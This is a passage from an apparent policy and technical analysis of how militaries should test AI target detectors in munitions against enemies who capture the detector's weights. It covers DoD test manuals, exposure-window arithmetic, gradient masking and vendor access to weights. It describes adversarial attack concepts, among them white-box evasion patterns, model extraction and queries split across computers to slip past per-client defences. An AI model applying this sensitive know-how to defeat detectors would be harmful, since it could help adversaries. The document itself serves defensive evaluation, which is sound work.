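Managers also had trouble finding out what the enemy could do. One office received several contradictory intelligence assessments. An anti-tamper official told GAO that other programmes had the same problem, usually with assessments of how well foreign countries could reverse-engineer captured technology. The Defense Intelligence Agency group that wrote such assessments stopped completing them for about six months in 2006, and one office waited six to nine months for its assessment.

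Four of the five programmes with experience of choosing protections found it hard to tell how much protection was enough. The Missile Defense Agency had built a model to help, but the other services called it too long and complex. Too little protection could force a programme to add more later, which costs money and can reduce the weapon's performance. Some offices avoided the question by relying on ordinary information security. One of them treated information security and protection against tampering as interchangeable. GAO rejected this because meeting the rules for securing information does not guarantee enough protection against tampering.

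GAO recommended department-wide direction with common definitions. The department declined to issue it separately, saying an update already under way would deal with the problem. The 2015 directive and instruction now provide much of what GAO asked for, including the definitions and a shared database where every programme must record its critical information. GAO did not examine whether any programme's protections were sufficient, and its interviews are too old to show how well managers apply the current rules.

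It may be harder to judge how much protection is enough for a neural network than for the technologies GAO's interviewees had in mind, because estimates of the effort needed to read a detector from a sealed chip vary widely. A manager who wants six months of delay can't easily choose a protection when nobody knows which one would provide it.

### A required evasion test with no stated attacker

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) governs operational and live-fire tests of systems that use AI. Operational tests show whether a system works for its users in realistic conditions. Live-fire tests examine how well it survives attack and, if it is a weapon, what it does to a target. The manual took effect in December 2024 and concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as vehicle detectors do.

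The manual requires live-fire tests to include evasion, data poisoning (tampering with the data used to train or test a model), interrogation (querying the system for information) and extraction. It does not specify what the attacker knows. One team could attack a detector using only public surrogate models and another could use the detector's own weights, and both would meet the requirement for evasion attacks, even if their scores were very different.

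The manual requires testing for extraction, but its glossary defines extraction as using AI techniques to retrieve information or features from data, which is an ordinary use of AI, rather than as copying a model. Under a literal reading, a test team could meet the requirement without trying to steal the model. The intended meaning is probably the security one, since the term appears in a list of attacks.

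Testers should be able to get the weights. Under the manual, test organisations should help write contracts that give them access to the developer's training data, architectures and "trained parameters", which are the weights. The programme manager must also make the trained models available to the test team. This makes white-box testing easier, because a contractor could otherwise refuse to hand over the weights. But the stated purpose of the access is to evaluate how well the model performs, including the developer's results. A tester who has the weights for that purpose may still attack the detector as an enemy without them would.

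The manual extends testing beyond deployment. Programmes must decide in advance what will trigger new tests and list the measures to re-evaluate as the system and the threat change. The capture of a munition could be one of those triggers, but the manual doesn't mention it.

It also asks testers to support ways to return to an earlier version of a model when the current one causes problems. This is a sensible precaution against a faulty update, but it could make things worse after a leak, because the enemy may already have captured the earlier version and learned to fool it.

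### Physical access in cyber tests

The Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024), a manual that took effect on the same day, is more specific about access, but only for cyber attacks. Testers must state where the attacker starts and try every starting condition that applies to the system. The conditions combine physical access with logical access (also called virtual access), meaning the ability to interact with the software:

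| Physical access | Logical access | Example for a munition | In the manual's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | An enemy who only sees the munition in flight | Yes |
| No | Yes | An intruder in a connected network | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | A captor who has broken into the computer | Yes |
| Yes | No | A captor with a sealed computer | No |

Most captors would start from the combination the list omits. A test team can add it, or can start without access and try to gain it, but the list does not require a team to test whether someone holding a sealed munition can gain access.

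The same manual covers attacks on AI much more briefly. In a table of newer types of target, it tells testers to "consider" adversarial attacks on AI and data, with data poisoning as the example. The manual doesn't require teams to connect the two kinds of test. One team might copy the detector's weights from a munition during a cyber test and report the theft as a vulnerability, while another tested painted patterns without the weights. Neither would find out how well the munition performs against an enemy who steals the weights and uses them to design patterns to paint on trucks.

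Operational tests must represent the adversary's most likely and most dangerous courses of action, if these are "validated". A white-box attack could well be the most dangerous course of action against a detector. But a programme could object that intelligence agencies have not confirmed that any enemy has read weights from a captured munition, and the public record supports this. The requirement could therefore exclude an attack until an enemy has used it, even though the protection rules already assume that the enemy can get the weapon.

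The manual also requires testers to evaluate how well the owner can update and distribute the signatures that a system uses to identify radio and radar emissions. Replacing a leaked detector is similar, since an army must send new recognition data to every affected weapon before the enemy can exploit the old data again, but the manual doesn't require the same evaluation for detectors. The department's directive on autonomous weapons comes closer by requiring a demonstration that users can reprogram such a weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Missing a painted truck could count as unintended behaviour, but the directive doesn't require testers to measure how long it would take to update a whole stockpile.

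### What the guidebooks mean by adversarial testing

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives non-binding guidance to government teams that test systems during development. Its main concern is that a model can work well on average and still fail badly on particular inputs.

In a traditional test plan, testers choose a set of conditions, measure performance in each and estimate performance in between. This usually works for an aircraft, because a small change in speed or height has a small effect. A neural network's output can change abruptly after a tiny change to its input, so a detector could pass at every planned distance and angle and still miss a vehicle somewhere between them. The guidebook recommends search-based adversarial testing, in which testers use each result to choose the next input and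 so move towards the worst failures.

Here "adversarial" describes how testers search for failures. The search doesn't have to represent anything an enemy could do, and an enemy could run a similar search with knowledge the tester didn't have. The guidebook's advice on measuring performance and risk doesn't specify whether the search should use the weights. For robustness, it describes comparing a model's output on representative inputs and on slightly altered ones. The scores would be very different depending on whether the alterations were random or calculated from the gradient.

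It also suggests using mathematical methods, which can sometimes prove a limit on a trained model's worst errors for a stated range of inputs. Such a proof covers every input in that range, so it holds whether or not the attacker has the weights. Proving a useful limit for a full-size detector across changes in paint, weather and viewing angle would be far harder than for small changes to an image.

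The guidebook leaves cyber risks specific to AI to the third version of a separate guidebook on cyber testing. In the July 2025 webinar *Assessing DoD Mission Resilience*, Standard (2025) presented that version as brand-new and covered how to use threat assessments and descriptions of a system's attack surface to decide what to test. The methods in the Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) include adversarial testing, continuous testing and automatic safeguards that operate while the system runs.

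The Department of War's manual *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), which took effect on 25 February 2026, gives cyber testing greater force than earlier rules did. According to *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (Jamison, 2026), it requires cyber testing from early research through to updates after deployment, and makes adversarial testing a formal part of the process. An updated detector sent out after a leak would therefore need cyber testing too. Jamison's summary mentions supply chains and attack surfaces but not evasion attacks or model weights.

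### Advice, research and allied rules

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published a study of AI testing for the Air Force in 2023. The study relies on denying attackers the training data and the chance to query the model. Both measures suit a model that stays on a server better than one on a munition, because nobody can limit an enemy's queries to a captured unit. They may not be enough even on a server, since RAND's least informed attacker did most of the possible damage without the training data or any queries.

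In 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a programme called SABER to develop a red team (a group that plays the enemy) for battlefield AI. The team is meant to assess systems under operational conditions with techniques such as data poisoning, physical patches and model theft. The programme could combine tests that the manuals keep separate if the team steals a model and then uses it to design patches against the same system, but trying each technique separately would leave the same gap.

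The UK's 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, makes senior officers responsible for AI in their parts of the Ministry of Defence and covers safety and security throughout a system's life. NATO's revised AI strategy, also from 2024, calls for a shared approach to testing across the alliance. Such general documents can make somebody responsible for testing, but a British or allied tester would need more detailed instructions to know whether to use a detector's weights when attacking it.

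The US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, is more specific about theft. It gave the department 180 days to write a security policy for AI that addresses threats including model tampering and model extraction. It also calls for cyber and physical security standards for contractors that develop AI. These provisions are meant to prevent theft, which is separate from testing a model as if it had already been stolen. A contractor could meet strict security standards and still deliver a detector that nobody has tested against an attacker who has its weights.

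### Where the two sets of rules differ

The protection rules and the testing rules make different assumptions about capture. Anti-tamper planning assumes by default that the enemy can obtain the weapon. The testing rules require evasion attacks but let the test team decide what the attacker has, and they include physical access only in cyber tests.

An official could argue that these positions are compatible because anti-tamper keeps the weights secret even after the enemy captures the munition, so testers can reasonably attack the detector without them. This is plausible for a munition that reliably erases its key. For other munitions, the argument depends on anti-tamper preventing the enemy from extracting the weights, while the directive also accepts delaying it. A captor can also query a sealed munition that still works. Unless the programme can show that captured munitions stop working,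 a test that uses only transfer attacks therefore assumes less access than the default exposure rating implies.

Leaving the level of access open in the testing rules also makes sense, because the same manuals apply to a network that sorts satellite images on a guarded server and to one that flies into enemy territory every day. A single assumption would be wrong for one of them, but a risk assessment for each programme can account for the difference.

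That flexibility works only if risk assessors know how likely capture is. The programme's anti-tamper plan should contain that judgement, but the AI testing manual lists neither the plan nor its exposure rating among the inputs to the test strategy. Those inputs include a risk assessment, descriptions of the data and model, and performance measures. The survivability manual includes a system's protections in its risk assessment, so a careful team could find the rating there.

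The two groups of evaluators also supply different inputs to the same calculation. Those who test the anti-tamper protections learn something about q, the probability that the enemy holds the weights, while those who attack the detector measure R_bb, R_wb or both. The manuals contain no instruction to combine the results. A programme could follow both sets of rules and still have a munition with the highest exposure rating in its anti-tamper plan and a test report that gives only R_bb.

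## Should acceptance presume white-box access?

The US rules let a test team choose what its attacker knows, so the buyer of a munition's detector has to specify this in the contract. The buyer can test only against attackers who lack the model's weights, or require every system to reach a minimum score against attackers who have them. The buyer can also require that score only for systems that the enemy is likely to capture and exploit before the owner replaces the model.

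### Testing only against outsiders

The best evidence for black-box testing alone comes from research on what attackers actually do. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) found no real incident involving a calculated evasion attack in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. It also examined data from a security company's detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector was unsure about 9,000 pages. The vast majority looked unlike anything in its training data, and in a small sample of the rest the attackers had used decades-old tricks.

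Apruzzese and colleagues also looked at a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

On this view, an enemy will hide trucks with mud, nets and decoys, and the buyer should test against those instead of preparing for an attack that nobody has seen. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews well-known "real-world" attacks and points out that some would not serve a real attacker's goals, and that academics carried out others without malice. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar argument about software that detects intruders in network traffic. It argues that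 real attackers don't have such a model's gradients, that outsiders aren't supposed to be able to query it, and that most defences take a lot of resources for little benefit.

These arguments are persuasive for the systems they describe, but a munition delivers its model to the enemy. Apruzzese and colleagues are also cautious about their evidence. On whether real attackers compute gradients, they write, "We cannot prove it (yet)". A public database is unlikely to record a munition's failure to detect a truck.

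Even their economic reasoning gives an army some cause for concern. They expect a real attacker to choose the cheapest way to reach a goal, and a captured model makes a white-box attack much cheaper. The enemy can also spread the cost over every munition of the captured type.

### A white-box minimum for every system

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* argues for white-box testing on logical grounds, since a model that resists attackers with full knowledge also resists attackers with less, but the reverse does not hold. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) adds that surviving one transfer attack may be weak evidence that a model will survive others, because an attack's success depends heavily on how similar the surrogate is to the target. The 2018 paper also found that most proposed defences resisted the attacks in their original papers but remained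 highly vulnerable to better ones.

A uniform rule would also spare the buyer from estimating how often munitions fall into enemy hands. A contractor could not avoid the test by describing a detector as server software and later fitting it to a drone. *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (2025), a paper on military developmental testing, assumes that an enemy could capture a deployed model and expose its weights, but the tests it proposes measure how much a model reveals about its secret training data.

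Most of this literature compares defences, so researchers want a score that doesn't depend on secrecy, whereas a buyer needs a detector that will be useful next year. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* itself says that unconstrained attackers can typically get past every defence, so tests against them are better as sanity checks than as realistic threat models. If no available detector can pass a white-box test, requiring every detector to pass one amounts to banning detectors.

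### Deciding by exposure

Zhang and colleagues at RAND come closest to the third option. They recommend a threat assessment for each system that covers whether the enemy wants to interfere with it, what the enemy could plausibly do and at what cost, and how the owner could respond and at what cost. Their advice on spare models also depends on how likely a white-box attack is. Apruzzese and colleagues also want threat models based on cost, and see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because those attackers are more common.

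How fast the owner replaces the model matters as much as the chance of capture. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that attacks on intrusion detectors are especially impractical when the detectors' models change while in service. None of these works gives a rule for weapons, but one could be based on the exposure window.

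### Calculating the exposure window

In the formula for the exposure window, W = L − c − d, L is the model's time in service, c the time to capture and d the time to prepare an attack. When there is a window, the average robust accuracy over the version's life is

R = [ (c + d) · R_bb + W · R_wb ] / L

Suppose that R_bb is 70%, R_wb is 30% and the model serves for 12 months. The enemy captures a munition at month 2 and needs two months to build an attack. The enemy is then equipped from month 4 onwards, or for 8 of the 12 months, and the average is

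(4 · 70% + 8 · 30%) / 12 ≈ 43%

A test report that gave only R_bb would promise 70%. Here is what happens if only the replacement interval changes:

| Owner replaces the model every | Time the enemy is equipped | Average robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | None | 70% |
| 6 months | 2 of 6 months | 57% |
| 12 months | 8 of 12 months | 43% |
| 24 months | 20 of 24 months | 37% |
| 36 months | 32 of 36 months | 34% |

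Replacing the model every year instead of every three years gains only 9 points, while going from a year to six months gains 13. Most of the benefit comes as the interval approaches c + d, which is four months here. If the buyer requires an average of at least R_min, the longest acceptable interval is

L = (c + d) · (R_bb − R_wb) / (R_min − R_wb)

For an average of 60%, that is 4 · 40 / 30, or a little over five months. Another advantage of a fixed schedule is that the owner doesn't need to notice a capture.

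The enemy keeps the old version as a surrogate, so the table is optimistic in assuming that the enemy starts from nothing with each new one. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that attacks transfer between defended systems when their protective parts, such as an image-cleaning stage, have similar weaknesses. Attacks transferred poorly when the weaknesses differed. A contractor who uses the same robust component in every version may therefore give the enemy a head start.

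If attacks on the old version leave its successor with 50% accuracy rather than 70%, and the model is replaced every six months, each later version's average accuracy is 43% rather than 57%. That is the same average as in the first calculation for a model that served a whole year.

The values of c and d also depend on how the army uses the weapon. At the sortie rate reported for the Hornet, with one usable computer lost per 1,000 sorties, c is about nine days. If an experienced laboratory then needs a month, the owner would have to replace the model about nine times a year to retire each version before the laboratory finishes.

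### Why the average flatters the system

An average gives every month equal weight, but the enemy can save the attack for the battle that matters, and has two reasons to wait. RAND's researchers point out that an attack works only once if its target discovers it, and that attacks which make a detector miss something are hard to notice.

Suppose the munitions fly against 1,000 painted trucks in a year. On 900 of them the enemy uses patterns made from public models, and the munitions detect 70%. On the other 100, which form one decisive convoy, the enemy uses the pattern made from captured weights, and the munitions detect 30%. The detection rate for the year is 66%, which looks much better than 43%, but the munitions miss 70 trucks in the decisive convoy instead of the 30 they would have missed if the enemy had used public-model patterns there too.

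Waiting is risky for the enemy too, since the owner may replace the model before the battle. The owner can also keep back a version that has never flown and load it just before an offensive, so that the enemy has no copy when the fighting starts, although attacks on older versions may still work. Keeping a version back helps less when the enemy chooses the date.

An acceptance report should therefore state R_wb and the expected exposure window separately. The buyer can then ask whether the army could tolerate 30% on its worst day, a figure the average hides.

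### A white-box minimum may reject useful weapons

RAND's researchers think simpler deception is often cheaper than a calculated attack. Their desert patches failed to hide the Jeep even though the researchers had the detectors' weights. A buyer would be wrong to reject a useful munition because of a digital attack that nobody could paint on a truck.

But this objection applies to a badly designed test. The test by van Lier and colleagues let the attacker edit the munition's video, but a test can presume that the enemy has the weights without also letting it edit the video. Testers should use the weights to design paint, panels or nets, put them on real vehicles, and film them from the distances and angles at which the munition attacks. If well-prepared patterns fail, R_wb is high and the munition passes.

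Testers should run the attacks themselves rather than rely on published success rates. RAND's researchers reproduced many academic attacks but could not reproduce others, and they suspect that some published results were cherry-picked.

The same test should include simple deception, such as ordinary nets. If a net hides a truck as often as a pattern calculated from the detector's weights does, the weights give the enemy no added advantage, and the detector's failure against nets is a bigger problem than whether its weights stay secret.

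The buyer should also base the minimum on what the munition would replace. If an older munition finds only 25% of painted trucks because jamming cuts its radio link, a new one that finds 70% before the enemy has an attack and 30% afterwards is better in both cases. Rejecting it because 30% is below some general standard would leave the army worse off.

### The vendor must hand over the weights

A vendor may refuse white-box access because the weights are its most valuable property, or because part of the model belongs to another company. Sharing the weights also creates a security risk, because each additional copy could be stolen. This hardly matters for a munition, since thousands of copies will fly over enemy territory. For a model on a guarded server, theft is the main risk, and the tester's copy could noticeably increase it.

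The testers can instead work on the vendor's premises or on the guarded server, and take away only the results. The vendor could also provide a sealed program that accepts an image and returns the gradient, although someone independent must check that the gradient is correct. If the vendor runs the white-box attack alone, it has an incentive to run it badly, because a weak attack makes its product look better.

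Another compromise is for the vendor to train a second model on the same data in the same way and give that one to the testers. In RAND's experiment, such a copy was almost as useful to an attacker as the real weights. *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples* (2024) found that when attackers know the training data and method, the best transfer attack on CIFAR-10 comes within 7.3% of the success of the best white-box attack. The second model is a poorer substitute if the vendor has used a defence that resists only transfer attacks, as the *PubDef* classifier did. A buyer who accepts this compromise should at least require the vendor to disclose every defence.

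### Designers may sacrifice ordinary accuracy

Designers build for the test they have to pass, and making a model more robust usually makes it less accurate on vehicles without adversarial paint. Adversarial training has this effect, and so did a defence that RAND's researchers tried, which shuffled an image's pixels in a way that the enemy would find hard to copy. The shuffling made attacks much less effective but reduced the model's accuracy by 20%.

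How much accuracy is worth giving up depends on a, the share of vehicles that carry a calculated pattern. Suppose detector A finds 90% of ordinary vehicles and 30% of those with a white-box pattern, while detector B finds 80% and 55%. Detector A finds more vehicles overall when

90(1 − a) + 30a > 80(1 − a) + 55a

which means that a must be below about 29%. If the enemy paints only a few trucks, the less robust detector is the better purchase. This calculation has the same weakness as the average over time, since the few painted trucks may be the important ones.

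A buyer can set a separate minimum for accuracy on ordinary vehicles, so that a robust detector fails if it misses too many plain trucks. The contract can also let the vendor choose between a higher R_wb and a faster replacement schedule. Frequent replacement takes money and labour, but it doesn't make the detector less accurate on ordinary vehicles.

### A white-box test can fail for technical reasons

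Gradient attacks often fail on models that other attacks defeat, so a white-box test can miss the worst attack. A buyer therefore has reason to keep the transfer test as well.

Suppose the munition in the toy example from the section on transfer rounds each brightness to the nearest 0.05 before multiplying it by a weight. A very small change in brightness now has no effect on the score, so the gradient is zero. The attack formula therefore produces no change to the image, the score stays at 1.3, and the munition appears robust. But the pattern from the surrogate, which does no rounding, still lowers the munition's score to −0.2, and the munition misses the truck.

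Researchers call this gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three causes and a remedy for each:

- Rounding and similar steps make the gradient zero or wrong. The tester runs the model normally but calculates the gradient as if the step had changed nothing. In the toy example this restores the target's real weights to the formula, and the score falls well below zero.
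- Random choices inside the model make the gradient differ on every run. The tester averages over many runs.
- Very long chains of calculation make the gradient vanish or explode. The tester rewrites the problem so that the gradient no longer has to pass through the whole chain.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks completely defeated six of these and partly defeated the seventh. The best-known form of adversarial training did not rely on masking and kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

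The problem persists. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) studied a classifier that combines several noisy versions of each image, and reduced its accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from a reported 62% to 11%. Attackers also make mistakes. The first version of the study had a bug that allowed changes ten times larger than the rules permitted.

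A designer can also mask gradients without meaning to. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports severe masking in models that contain no rounding or other step that breaks the gradient. Military hardware can cause masking too. A munition's network may run in 8-bit integers, which involves a lot of rounding, and the side-channel defence that picks a random version of each layer makes the gradient random. A tester who attacks such a model with the simplest method will probably overstate R_wb.

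Athalye and colleagues list signs that a white-box attack has gone wrong, which a buyer can turn into checks for the acceptance report:

- A black-box attack does more damage than the white-box attack.
- An attack with a single step does better than one with many steps.
- Random changes fool the model where the gradient attack found nothing.
- A larger permitted change doesn't make the attack more successful.
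- The attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the change.

Some of these comparisons require the tester to also run attacks that don't use the model's gradient. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes a simple attack of this kind, in which the attacker tries random changes, keeps the best and repeats. *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) recommends testing every defence against an attacker who knows the model's full details and against one who knows only how the model was trained. For acceptance, R_wb should be the lowest accuracy from any of these tests, because an enemy with the weights can use all of the attacks.

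### A munition, a vehicle and a server

Suppose three systems have the same test results as before, 70% without the weights and 30% with them, and the buyer requires 50%. A buyer who tests only against outsiders accepts all three, and one who demands a white-box minimum everywhere rejects all three. The exposure calculation separates them. The times and probabilities here are assumptions:

| | Loitering munition | Ground vehicle's sensor | Image analysis on a guarded server |
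|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy obtains the model | After half a month | After 12 months | 7% chance in a year |
| Time to prepare an attack | 2 months | 4 months | None, to be cautious |
| Replacement interval | 6 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| Time the enemy is equipped | 3.5 of 6 months | 8 of 24 months | At most 7% of the time on average |
| Average robust accuracy | 47% | 57% | At least 67% |

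The munition fails even on the average, which makes it look better than it is. Its buyer should presume white-box access and require a satisfactory R_wb in physical tests. The alternative is to limit exposure by replacing the model about every eleven weeks, which would be hard for munitions in sealed crates.

Reliable key erasure could justify relaxing the presumption of white-box access, but showing that it is reliable takes many tests. To be 95% confident that erasure fails in fewer than 1 in 100 crashes, testers need 299 crashes without a failure. Testers should also attack a sealed unit through queries, since Suya and colleagues give a locked model in the attacker's possession as the most concrete example of unlimited query access.

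The vehicle passes on the average, but its crew spends eight months at 30%. Replacing the model every 16 months would eliminate this period, which is realistic for a vehicle that regularly returns to a workshop. A vehicle can also carry several sensors and heavier protection against tampering.

The tests must then cover the combination of sensors, since one sensor won't necessarily correct another's mistake. RAND's researchers cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had a camera, radar and a laser scanner, but in the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software changed the pedestrian's classification at least six times and discarded the record of her movements each time. Nobody had attacked the car, but an enemy who could cause similar confusion in one sensor might defeat a system that combines several. The researchers recommend keeping a continuous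 record of each object instead of relying on a vote among the sensors.

A strong black-box result is enough for the server if the owner can keep intruders out. Van Lier and colleagues list insiders, cyber theft and interference with updates as ways they could get in. They consider a successful white-box attack on a military system generally unlikely but potentially severe. Testers should still measure R_wb on the server, without setting a minimum, so the owner knows how urgently to replace the model after a theft.

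They should also try to copy the model through queries. Schwarzer and colleagues point out that existing defences check each client separately for suspicious patterns, which suggests that an attacker who controls several computers on the network could divide the queries among them.

| System | What it must pass | What would change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition | Physical white-box test, transfer tests, queries to a sealed unit, cheap deception | Accept a lower R_wb if erasure proves reliable and queries to a sealed unit reveal little, or if fleet-wide updates beat the enemy's preparation time |
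| Ground vehicle's sensor | White-box and transfer tests of all sensors together, a timed model replacement | Require a higher R_wb if vehicles fall into enemy hands sooner than expected or updates take too long |
| Image analysis on a guarded server | Transfer tests, query tests from several clients, an intrusion test | Require a minimum R_wb if testers can steal or copy the model, or if attacks on its public base model work almost as well as white-box attacks |

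If the contractor later puts the server's model on a drone, both systems will have to meet the munition's requirements.
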